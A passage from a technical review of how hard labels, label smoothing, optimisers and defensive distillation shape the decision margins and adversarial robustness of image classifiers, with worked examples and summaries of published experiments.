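Experiments suggest that the effect also occurs well outside the conditions covered by the proof. Vardi and colleagues drew random inputs in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000, gave them random labels, and trained networks with 1,000 neurons until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. The largest training sets had d^1.5 inputs, or about 31,600 in 1,000 dimensions. For every size of training set, a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all the inputs whose gaps were within 10 per cent of the smallest. These inputs made up at least 92 per cent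 of the data. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

This is good evidence that the limit on the number of inputs is an artefact of the proof, but weaker evidence about image classifiers, which learn from structured data and rarely reach such a low loss.

The theorem applies only to hard labels, because it requires weights that grow without bound. A network trained on soft labels may still be vulnerable to small perturbations.

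### Clustered data and a different activation function

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs and larger training sets. The data form k Gaussian clusters, each with a centre of length √d and one of two class labels. Only the cluster centres need to be nearly orthogonal. With about k ln² d training inputs, enough to include every cluster, a network at a stationary point is guaranteed to classify almost all new inputs correctly. But a perturbation of order √(d/k) along the label-weighted sum of the centres changes the predicted class of almost all of them.

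A robust network also exists for these data. It has one neuron per cluster, each with a bias of −2, and on almost all inputs it withstands perturbations of √d/8, or 12.5 in 10,000 dimensions. Again, the contrast appears only as d and k grow. In 10,000 dimensions, the assumptions allow at most 26 clusters even if each has a radius of only about 1, which makes √(d/k) about 20.

If the clusters are tight, even the simple nearest-neighbour rule is robust. It gives a new input the label of the closest training input, and Frei and colleagues point out that flipping its decision takes a perturbation of order √d. The rule uses the same data and hard labels as the network, so neither the data nor the labels make a small margin unavoidable in this setting, and the cause must lie in the network and how it trains.

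Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, responded by changing the network. They kept the two-class hard labels and the loss but replaced the output of each neuron, max(0, w·x), with

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

For p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. Min and Vidal scaled the data so that the K cluster centres have length 1 and compared two classifiers. The first has one ReLU neuron per class, pointing in the average direction of that class's clusters, like the last network in the table above. It withstands perturbations of size up to about 1/√K. The second has one neuron per cluster and uses a power p of at least 2. If the clusters are tight enough, it withstands perturbations of size up to about 0.71 for any number of clusters.

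A perturbation can move an input away from the centre of a class 1 cluster by adding a small multiple of every class 2 centre. In the first classifier, these small contributions add up. In the second, with p = 3, a contribution of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001, so spreading the perturbation over many clusters achieves little. The shortest path to the boundary then leads towards a single class 2 centre. The two centres are √2 apart, and the boundary is halfway between them.

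The power also affects where the neurons point after training. If the initial weights are very small, each neuron first rotates towards a weighted mix of the training inputs that activate it. For a ReLU neuron, all these inputs in its own class have equal weight, so it tends to settle near the class average. With p = 3, the weight of an input is proportional to the squared cosine of its angle to the neuron, which favours the nearest cluster. Min and Vidal proved that, when the training inputs are exactly the cluster centres, a ReLU neuron close to the class average stays close during this early phase. With p of at least 3, a neuron that starts some distance from the average gets no closer.

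They conjecture, but have not proved, that training leads all the way to the two classifiers. Their simulations support this. With ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the dominant neurons in the ReLU network lined up with the two class averages, while those in the network with p = 3 lined up with the ten cluster centres. The network with p = 3 was also much more robust against PGD attacks.

Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a collection of real handwritten digit images. Higher powers improved accuracy under per-pixel perturbations and slightly improved it on unperturbed images. However, the neurons did not align with individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain. High powers can also make gradients vanish, so gradient masking is possible, although Min and Vidal report similar gains on ordinary ten-digit classification under several kinds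 of attack.

The new activation function shows that hard labels are compatible with much larger margins. The labels still matter, though, because they merge several clusters into one class. If every cluster had its own one-hot label, the labels would be just as hard but would divide the data more finely. The maximum-margin linear classifier would then separate the centres μᵢ and μⱼ along μᵢ − μⱼ, and its margin at each centre would also be 0.71.

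### Margins in different directions

Real images do not form nearly orthogonal clusters, so finding where an image classifier's boundary lies requires measurement. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) used a version of DeepFool that searches only within chosen directions. They first tested it on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where one dimension indicated the class and the other 99 contained only noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 when the search was limited to three random directions perpendicular to it.

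The input space of images can be split by spatial frequency. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine texture. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, while networks trained on CIFAR-10 had more even margins.

To test whether the data or the architecture caused this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins largely moved to the high frequencies. They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The resulting network had large margins at those frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images fell by only about 3 per cent.

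The labels and architecture stayed the same in both tests, so the changes in the images must have moved the boundary. Hard labels require the network to separate the classes, but the data determine which directions it can use. Training places the boundary across directions that help separate the classes, and some of these may be predictive but fragile.

Training does not always produce the separating boundary with the largest input margin. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a data set that a network can separate in two ways. The first coordinate is ε for one class and −ε for the other. Along the second coordinate, the classes alternate every 10 units, so boundaries halfway between them would leave a margin of 5. When ε was below 0.2, the trained networks used the alternating pattern. When ε exceeded 0.5, they abruptly switched to the first coordinate. At ε = 1, they therefore used a boundary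 with a margin of at most 1, although a margin of 5 was available.

The switch occurred with every random seed, and the networks classified all test inputs correctly on both sides of it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours boundaries that keep inputs of the same class connected, by a straight path if possible. Whatever the mechanism, it makes the networks less robust here, and the labels are the same for every value of ε.

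### How the optimiser changes the margin

Gunasekar and colleagues showed that the optimiser determines which margin grows, and *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended this result to deep networks. The theorem covers steepest descent in any norm, for networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms or skip connections have this property.

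The proof takes a smooth approximation to the smallest gap, divides it by the matching power of the weight norm, and shows that this ratio never falls once the network has fitted the training data. The weights again turn towards stationary points of a maximum-margin problem, now stated in the optimiser's norm. A version published in 2025 proved this only for norms whose square is smooth. The current proof also covers coordinate descent and sign descent, whose norms don't meet that condition. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

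Even in a linear classifier, sign descent can leave a smaller margin per pixel than gradient descent. In the earlier example of images with 101 pixel values, the hard labels are the same for every optimiser. Gradient descent favours a classifier that withstands changes of 0.18 per pixel, and coordinate descent favours one that withstands changes of 1. Sign descent keeps the largest weight small, which favours equal weights on all pixels. If every weight is 1, the gap is 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 and the absolute weights sum to 101, so a change of 11/101 ≈ 0.11 per pixel reaches the boundary.

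Adam, a widely used optimiser, behaves much like sign descent for most of a typical run. Earlier theory predicted that it ends up with the same margin as gradient descent, because of a tiny constant that Adam uses to avoid division by zero. Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer networks on pairs of MNIST digits and found both behaviours at different times. After fitting the data, Adam first increased the margin that sign descent maximises. Once the loss fell below 10⁻⁷, long after accuracy had stopped changing, that margin shrank somewhat and the Euclidean margin, which gradient descent maximises, slowly grew.

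Shampoo, an optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, increased the margin relative to the spectral norm. This norm is the most a layer can stretch its input, so it limits the slope of the gap more directly than the other two norms do. In a network with a fixed last layer, a larger spectral margin therefore raises the guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary.

These experiments tracked margins relative to the weights and did not attack the networks, so they do not show how much the choice of optimiser changes robust accuracy. Tsilivis and colleagues do cite experiments by Lyu and Li in which maximising the margin improved robustness. This is compatible with the findings of Vardi and colleagues, because a growing margin relative to the weights can raise the guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary while the actual distance remains far below what another network could achieve.

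### Vulnerability without labels

Networks can be vulnerable before training. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that small perturbations change the output of many random ReLU networks whose layers narrow rapidly. In 2021, Bubeck and colleagues extended the result to two-layer networks in general, and Bartlett and colleagues extended it to a large family of deeper networks.

A rough calculation for a random two-layer network shows why. The network has k neurons and no biases, the entries of each wⱼ are drawn at random with variance 1/d, and each vⱼ is 1/√k or −1/√k at random. For an input of length √d, every neuron then receives a random number with variance 1. About half the neurons are active, and their outputs partly cancel, so the gap is typically about 0.7. The length of the slope is also about 0.7. To first order, the distance to the boundary is the gap divided by the length of the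 slope, which is about 1 whatever the dimension. In 10,000 dimensions, that is 1 per cent of the length of the input.

This network has not been trained on any labels, so labels cannot be the only source of small margins. But both Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues caution that trained networks are not random, so what is true before training may not be true afterwards. The random-network results show that networks are vulnerable when training starts, but they do not explain why networks remain vulnerable after training on hard labels.

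A second group of results concerns the data alone. Min and Vidal cite proofs by Fawzi and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues, and Dohmatob that no robust classifier exists for certain data distributions. The simplest case is data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Suppose the sphere has radius 100 in 10,000 dimensions and a classifier assigns half of it to each class. The boundary with the fewest inputs close to it divides the sphere into two hemispheres. An input's distance from this boundary is almost exactly the size of one coordinate, and that coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. So even with the best boundary, about 99.7 per cent of inputs are within a distance of 3 of the other class.

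This means that no label format, hard or soft, could make a classifier robust on evenly spread data. It is consistent with the robust network of Vardi and colleagues, which withstands perturbations of size 12.5, because their guarantee covers only the training inputs, a vanishing fraction of the sphere.

Whether the limit matters for photographs depends on how they are distributed. According to Min and Vidal, Pal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate in a very small part of the input space. Images of recognisable objects plausibly do, since almost every random array of pixels looks like noise. More direct evidence that geometry is not the main obstacle comes from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who measured much larger margins in networks after adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than after ordinary training on the same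 images.

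## What soft labels change in the boundary and what they leave

The maximum-margin results all depend on weights that grow without bound because the network's output can approach a one-hot target but never reach it. A network can match a soft label with no zero entries exactly, using finite weights, so training can converge and the hard-label theorems no longer predict where the boundary ends up. A separate theory covers linear classifiers trained on such soft labels, but it gives no general reason to expect larger input margins.

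### Where the logits stop

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is prediction minus target, so the loss is lowest when the two are equal. Under the softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. If class 1 is correct, its logit gap to class j at the optimum is therefore

z₁ − zⱼ = ln(q₁ / qⱼ)

Label smoothing gives the correct class a weight of 1 − α + α/K and every other class α/K. All the gaps then have the same optimum:

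ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

With ten classes, this gap is about 4.5 at α = 0.1 and 0.75 at α = 0.9. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, it is 9.1. For the cat photograph, with three classes, smoothing with α = 0.1 would reduce the gaps of 8 and 10 to ln 28 ≈ 3.3.

Soft labels that give a class zero probability still leave a logit gap without a limit. The annotators' label (0.8, 0.2, 0) sets the gap between the top class and dog at ln 4 ≈ 1.4, but its fox entry is zero, so training can keep lowering the fox logit.

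Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, wrote the smoothed loss in terms of the gaps Mⱼ = z₁ − zⱼ:

ℓ = (α/K) Σⱼ Mⱼ + log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−Mⱼ))

The logarithm is the ordinary hard-label loss, which always falls as the gaps grow. The sum in front of it rises with them. The derivative with respect to Mⱼ is α/K − pⱼ, so a gap grows until the predicted probability of the wrong class has dropped to α/K, and there it stops. Fu and colleagues also reported the approximate range of the logits in trained networks, and the formula for ten classes matches it well:

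| α | Lowest and highest logit | Spread | Optimal gap for K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.00 and 15 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.1 | −0.55 and 4.5 | 5.05 | 4.51 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 and 3.0 | 3.40 | 3.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.30 and 2.2 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| 0.7 | −0.20 and 1.6 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | −0.08 and 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

When α is small, the derivative can be much larger in magnitude for a gap that is too small than for one that is too large. With ten classes and α = 0.1, it can reach almost −1 in the first case but never exceeds 0.01 in the second. Light smoothing therefore widens gaps that are too small about as strongly as a hard label does, but only weakly shrinks those that are too large.

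### Smoothing as a penalty on the logit gap

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, proved a more general version of this split. Take any soft label of the form q = (1 − α)y + αq′, where y is the one-hot target and q′ is some other distribution over the classes. The cross-entropy is then

−log p₁ + α Σₖ (yₖ − q′ₖ) log pₖ

Each log pₖ equals zₖ minus a term that is the same for every class. The entries of y − q′ sum to zero, so the shared term cancels and leaves

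−log p₁ + α (z₁ − Σₖ q′ₖ zₖ)

This is the hard-label loss plus a penalty of α times the amount by which the correct logit exceeds a weighted average of all the logits. For the cat photograph, the logits 10, 2 and 0 average 4, so with uniform smoothing the penalty is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, while the hard-label loss is only 0.0004.

Goibert and Dohmatob used the theorem to compare several ways of distributing the weight α. Their standard version spreads it over the wrong classes only, which makes the penalty α times the average gap. "Adversarial" label smoothing gives all of it to the class with the lowest logit. This label raises the loss most among those that leave at least 1 − α on the correct class. "Second-best" smoothing gives all of it to the wrong class with the highest logit. In the cat example, the three penalties are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. A fourth version uses a temperature to interpolate between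 the standard and adversarial versions.

All these methods penalise the logit gap, which is the numerator in the estimate of the input margin. Goibert and Dohmatob remark that the second-best penalty is the opposite of the hinge loss, the loss that support vector machines use to widen the gap to the closest rival. Their case for robustness rests on the denominator. To first order, they argue, a gradient-sign attack of size ε succeeds if

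ε ≥ 1 / ‖∇z₁ − ∇zⱼ‖₁

and since smoothing makes this difference between gradients smaller, the attacker needs a larger ε.

The 1 in the numerator should be the logit gap, z₁ − zⱼ. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019), which Goibert and Dohmatob drew on for the argument, has the correct ratio. The error matters because the gap and the slope can shrink together without moving the boundary, as they do when all the logits are halved.

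Shafahi and colleagues measured the logit gap and the slope on MNIST test images for a network trained with α = 0.75. The slope fell, but the logit gap shrank enough to cancel the benefit, and the network was very slightly less robust than one trained on hard labels. Adversarial training also shrank both, but it shrank the slope much more than the gap. A network can therefore have a small logit gap and a large input margin, but shrinking the gap does not by itself produce a large margin.

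These measurements are straight-line estimates, and their accuracy varies. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 8/255, the estimated robust accuracy was 55.0 per cent, close to the 56.2 per cent measured under an attack on the cross-entropy. For an adversarially trained MNIST network and the much larger budget of 0.3, the estimate was 56.7 per cent and the measured accuracy 95.3. Shafahi and colleagues also point out that smoothing acts only on images like those in the training set, and perturbed images are slightly unlike them. When they added random noise to the training images to extend the effect, the measured slope fell sharply. But a very small slope at the image itself can also be a sign of gradient masking.

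For linear classifiers on separable data, training with hard labels leads to the SVM solution, but training with soft labels does not. This doesn't fit Goibert and Dohmatob's geometric argument that label smoothing, by penalising very confident predictions, pushes the boundary towards the middle of the space between the classes, much as an SVM does.

### Clustering instead of margin maximisation

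Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, worked out where soft labels put the boundary. They use the same setup as the maximum-margin theorem, a two-class linear classifier without a bias, and multiply each input by its label, 1 or −1. To the hard-label loss they add any convex penalty, such as label smoothing, that has the same value for logit gaps of equal size and opposite sign.

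With such a penalty, the loss on a single input is lowest at some finite gap g*. A single w determines the gaps for all inputs, so they usually can't all equal g*. The best w therefore keeps them as close to g* as possible. Under soft labels every input continues to influence w, including those already far on the correct side, whereas under hard labels only the inputs nearest the boundary ultimately do.

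For Gaussian data, the best direction has an exact formula. Let the inputs, after multiplication by their labels, have mean μ and covariance Σ, the matrix that records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The gap w·x is itself Gaussian, with mean m = w·μ and variance s² = w·Σw, so the expected loss depends only on m and s.
2. For a fixed m, a wider spread never lowers the expected loss, because the loss is convex.
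3. Doubling w doubles both m and s, so the ratio s/m depends only on the direction of w. If one direction has a smaller ratio than another, scaling it to the same m gives it a smaller s and a loss that is no higher. The best direction is the one with the smallest s/m.
4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that direction is Σ⁻¹μ.

The direction Σ⁻¹μ is Fisher's linear discriminant, introduced in 1936. It does not depend on the smoothing strength α, so stronger smoothing shortens w and draws the logits together but does not move the boundary. If the loss is quadratic and there are more training inputs than dimensions, w has this direction whatever the distribution of the data, with μ and Σ being the mean and covariance of the training set. Beck and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately more widely, since almost any smooth loss is close to quadratic near its minimum.

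Their simulations support this. On artificial data with heavier tails than a Gaussian, the direction jumped as soon as α rose above zero and then changed little. When they trained a linear classifier on fixed features from an image network, accuracy also jumped and then levelled off as the penalty grew. Both tests penalized the squared logits instead of using label smoothing. Very light penalties take a long time to take effect. In simulations with separable data, the classifier first moved toward the hard-label solution and turned away from it only later, and the delay grew without limit as α approached zero.

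One of their theorems implies that reducing the noise in the data can make the regularised classifier more vulnerable to perturbations. Suppose that one direction contains the signal and all the others contain only noise. If the noise shrinks to a tenth of its size, the weights on the noise directions become ten times larger, so the gaps and the accuracy stay exactly the same. But those weights are also the slope of the gap, so a perturbation of a given length along the noise directions now moves the gap ten times as far. Beck and colleagues present the invariance as a strength, which it is for accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

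### How one distant input moves the boundary

A small example illustrates how clustering can reduce the smallest margin. Suppose a classifier has no bias and three inputs, multiplied by their labels, lie at (1, 1), (1, −1) and (4, 1). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which gives gaps of 1, 1 and 4. Because this vector has length 1, the gaps are also the distances to the boundary, so the smallest margin is 1.

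Now fit all three gaps to the same target by least squares, as a stand-in for the soft-label loss. With a target of 1, setting the derivatives to zero gives

18w₁ + 4w₂ = 6 and 4w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

The solution is proportional to (7, −3), so the gaps are in the ratio 4 : 10 : 25. Dividing by the length of (7, −3), √58, gives distances of 0.53, 1.31 and 3.28, so the smallest margin has almost halved.

The input at (4, 1) causes this, because its gap under the maximum-margin solution is four times as large as the others and a negative w₂ reduces it. A negative w₂ also reduces the gap at (1, 1), which was already small, yet it makes the gaps only slightly more uniform. The ratio of their standard deviation to their mean falls from 0.71 to 0.68.

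Least squares treats a gap that is too large as harshly as one that is too small, whereas lightly smoothed cross-entropy does not. Minimising the actual smoothed loss on the same three inputs shows how far the stand-in can be trusted:

| Training target | Direction of w | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, in the limit | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Smoothed labels, α = 0.01 | (1, −0.04) | 0.96 |
| Smoothed labels, α = 0.1 | (1, −0.11) | 0.88 |
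| Smoothed labels, α = 0.5 | (1, −0.36) | 0.60 |
| Smoothed labels, α = 0.9 | (1, −0.43) | 0.53 |
| Equal gaps, least squares | (1, −0.43) | 0.53 |

At α = 0.1 the optimal gap for two classes is 2.9, and the distant input has a gap of 6.9. The pull on that input is about 0.05, so the input barely tilts the boundary. At α = 0.9 the optimal gap is 0.2, all three gaps are small, and the loss is nearly quadratic over such a short range.

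The smoothing strength matters here. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a three-point dataset is not Gaussian and the lightly smoothed loss is not quadratic. Beck and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own three-point examples, where changing the target of a quadratic loss did not change the direction, but adding a term that penalises only wrong predictions did.

The comparison favours hard labels by construction, because no linear rule can beat the maximum-margin solution on the smallest Euclidean margin of the training inputs. Gradient descent also takes an extremely long time to reach that solution. When all the inputs can reach the same gap at once, as in the earlier two-point example, smoothing yields the same line as hard labels. The calculation still shows that soft labels do not generally push the boundary away from the closest inputs.

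### Many weak features

A second example assumes enough training data that the margins of individual inputs don't matter. Each input has 101 features. In class 1, the first feature has mean 1 and each of the other hundred has mean 0.2. In class 2, the means are −1 and −0.2. Every feature has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker may change each feature by up to ε = 0.3.

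Goibert and Dohmatob give the accuracy of any linear rule on such data. After multiplication by the label, the gap has mean w·μ and standard deviation √(Σⱼ σⱼ²wⱼ²), where σⱼ is the noise in feature j. The worst perturbation lowers the gap by ε‖w‖₁, so robust accuracy is

Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / √(Σⱼ σⱼ²wⱼ²) )

where Φ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below the given value. They also proved that the most robust linear rule has weights proportional to

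sign(μⱼ) max(0, |μⱼ| − ε) / σⱼ²

so it ignores every feature whose mean is smaller than the budget. Here that leaves only the first.

Fisher's direction, by contrast, weights each feature by its mean. Without an attack, the average gap is 1 + 100 × 0.04 = 5 and its standard deviation is √5. The attack subtracts 0.3 × (1 + 100 × 0.2) = 6.3, which makes the average gap negative:

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at ε = 0.3 |
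|---|---|---|
| Fisher's direction, all features | 98.7% | 28% |
| First feature only (most robust) | 84% | 76% |
| The hundred weak features only | 97.7% | 16% |

Each weak feature alone is right only 58 per cent of the time, but together they are more accurate than the strong feature. They also make Fisher's rule fragile. A change of 0.3 to every feature moves the mean of each of the hundred weak ones from 0.2 to −0.1, so on average they all point to the wrong class. For changes smaller than about 0.15, Fisher's rule is still better than the strong feature alone.

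Smoothed labels lead to Fisher's direction here, by the theorem of Beck and colleagues. So do hard labels. With unlimited data the two classes overlap, no w separates them, and the weights of a logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy) stay finite. The expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The true probability of class 1, which Goibert and Dohmatob also derive, is

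1 / (1 + exp(−2 Σⱼ μⱼxⱼ/σⱼ²))

This has the form of a logistic regression with weights 2μⱼ/σⱼ², which is twice Fisher's solution. Beck and colleagues' convexity argument gives the same answer, because the hard-label loss is also convex. Smoothing changes only the length of w, and classifiers trained on hard or soft labels score 98.7 per cent without an attack and 28 per cent under attack.

With little data, hard and soft labels can lead to different solutions. Beck and colleagues cite the classical result that a linear rule can fit any labelling of a large, generic data set once the number of dimensions exceeds half the number of inputs. With 101 features, this applies below roughly 200 inputs, where hard labels lead to a maximum-margin solution and soft labels to a clustered one. Which solution is more robust depends on the sample.

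The theorem applies to the loss in Goibert and Dohmatob's experiment when the smoothing parameter α is below 0.5, although their results seem to contradict the equivalence. On Gaussian data whose features became steadily less informative, adversarial label smoothing gave more weight to the stronger features, while the Bayes rule, the most accurate rule possible, weighted all features equally. The smoothed classifiers were more accurate under attack and nearly as accurate without one. In this two-class setting, their loss is log(1 + exp(−g)) + α max(0, g), where g is the gap. It is convex and, for these values of α, has a single minimum at a positive gap. With unlimited data, the best direction is therefore that of the Bayes rule.

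The advantage must therefore come from a finite sample or from unfinished training. Unfinished training is a plausible cause, because the first step of gradient descent from zero weights points along the class mean, which already favours the stronger features. The Bayes rule in the comparison came from a formula, without training.

The 101-feature rule is fragile only when the perturbation limit applies to each feature separately. Changing every feature by 0.3 gives a Euclidean length of about 3, and in the Euclidean norm Fisher's direction is the most robust choice for these data. When the noise is unequal, Fisher's direction can be fragile in the Euclidean norm too. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and noise 1, and another has mean 0.1 and noise 0.02. Fisher's weights, μⱼ/σⱼ², are 1 and 250. The rule is almost never wrong on unperturbed inputs, yet a typical input lies only 0.10 from the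 boundary, compared with 1 for a rule that uses the first feature alone.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analysed this mismatch between the noise in the data and the norm that limits the attacker. For a given total variance, the attacker gains least when the noise is equal in all directions. They also showed what adversarial training does in the Gaussian case. It learns the same mean but replaces the covariance Σ with the larger

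½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the two variances in the example rise from 1 and 0.0004 to about 1.19 and 0.107. The weights become 0.84 and 0.94, so the quiet feature no longer dominates. The labels remain hard throughout.

### Predictive but fragile features in images

Ilyas and colleagues use these ideas to explain the vulnerability of image classifiers. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation of every input, and non-robust otherwise. In the 101-feature example, the first feature is robustly useful and the other hundred are useful but non-robust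 at ε = 0.3.

An ordinary classification loss favors features that predict the label and doesn't measure whether they are robust to small perturbations. Uniform label smoothing doesn't change this. The smoothed target is (1 − α) times the one-hot target plus a constant, so every feature's covariance with the target shrinks by the same factor, 1 − α, and its correlation with the target stays the same. A fragile feature that predicts the class therefore predicts the smoothed label equally well. This argument doesn't cover soft labels that differ between images of the same class, such as those from annotators or a teacher network.

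Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features by building training sets in which only the fragile features were informative. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a target class at random, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image as that class. A perturbed picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person but might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images classified 63.3 per cent of the unperturbed test images correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after training on the original data and 10 per cent for guessing.

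In a harder version, the target class depended on the true class, so that all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. Learning from the visible content of the images would now lead the network to the wrong answer, but it still reached 43.7 per cent accuracy. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9 per cent in the easier version and 64.4 per cent in the harder one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. Perturbations that look like noise therefore contain patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs, and a network will learn them if they lower the loss.

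This may also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the harder data set, which contained perturbations made for the network ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these perturbations, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial perturbations also fooled an ordinary network of that architecture.

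In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove fragile features by altering the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on the altered images, with the usual loss, produced a network with some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, robust accuracy at a budget of 3/255 rose from 3.7 to 42.2 per cent. At 8/255 it was only 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on the altered images again relied on fragile features, and they argue that robust features are partly made of fragile ones. Changing the data can therefore move the boundary without changing the loss, but at the usual budget it has not replaced adversarial training.

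*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns should be called features. It argues that if these noise-like patterns were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This objection concerns how widely useful the patterns are. The patterns only need to predict the class in the task at hand to matter for how labels affect a classifier, and the accuracies on the original test images show that they do.

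Other adversarial perturbations don't rely on predictive patterns. To tell the two kinds apart, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points and checked whether a perturbation made for the original also changed the copies' outputs. At a budget of 1/255, about 64 per cent of the successful perturbations left the copies almost unaffected, which suggests that they exploited a flaw specific to the original network. At 8/255 the figure was 0.2 per cent. When the researchers built a training set from perturbations that don't transfer to other networks, a network trained on it did no better than chance on normal images. These flaws need an explanation other than predictive features, but they account for very few of the successful attacks on ordinary networks at the budgets that most tests use.

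## How models trained on smoothed and distilled labels fare under attack

Most of the robustness that soft labels seemed to provide in the first experiments disappeared when researchers changed the attacks. In those experiments, networks trained on softened labels stayed accurate under attacks that reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero. This suggested that soft labels enlarge input margins, although theory gives no general reason to expect that.

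### Defensive distillation

Distillation usually trains a small network to copy a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same architecture. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on hard labels, with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T.
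2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and keep its output probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network on these labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network to classify new images, with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues argued that hard labels force a network into overconfident predictions, whereas soft labels also record which classes an image resembles. A badly written 7 might get probabilities of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. They also showed that for fixed logits, raising the temperature T makes the output probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. They expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity when the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis. They acknowledged that the second network should in principle converge to a copy of the first, and attributed the benefit to imperfect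 training.

They tested nine-layer convolutional networks with an attack known as JSMA, which changes a few input values by a large amount. The attack could alter up to 112 values and tried to move each of 100 test images into each of the nine wrong classes. Its success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
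|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation changed accuracy on unperturbed images by less than 1.4 percentage points. In a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported that the method also protects against FGSM.

Papernot and colleagues defined robustness as the average input margin, meaning the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. They measured a rise from 1.55 to 14.08 per cent of the input values on MNIST. But 14.08 per cent of an MNIST image is 110 pixels, just short of the attack's limit of 112, so the figure probably reflects the point at which the attack stopped.

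Distillation probably had this effect because it shrank the gradients available to the attack. In their measurements, the average gradient at T = 100 was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with only eight without distillation.

### A saturated softmax

These tiny gradients come from the change of temperature. During training the softmax acts on z/T, so the loss is lowest when the logit gap is

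z₁ − zⱼ = T ln(q₁ / qⱼ)

At T = 100, a soft label of 0.8 and 0.2 leads to a gap of 139 between the two logits. When the temperature returns to 1, the probability of the wrong class is exp(−139), or about 10⁻⁶⁰. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. The prediction then equals the hard label exactly, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

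Training on soft labels at a high temperature can produce a network that is far more confident than one trained on hard labels at a temperature of 1. But resetting the temperature only rescales the logits, so the decision boundary and each input's distance from it stay the same.

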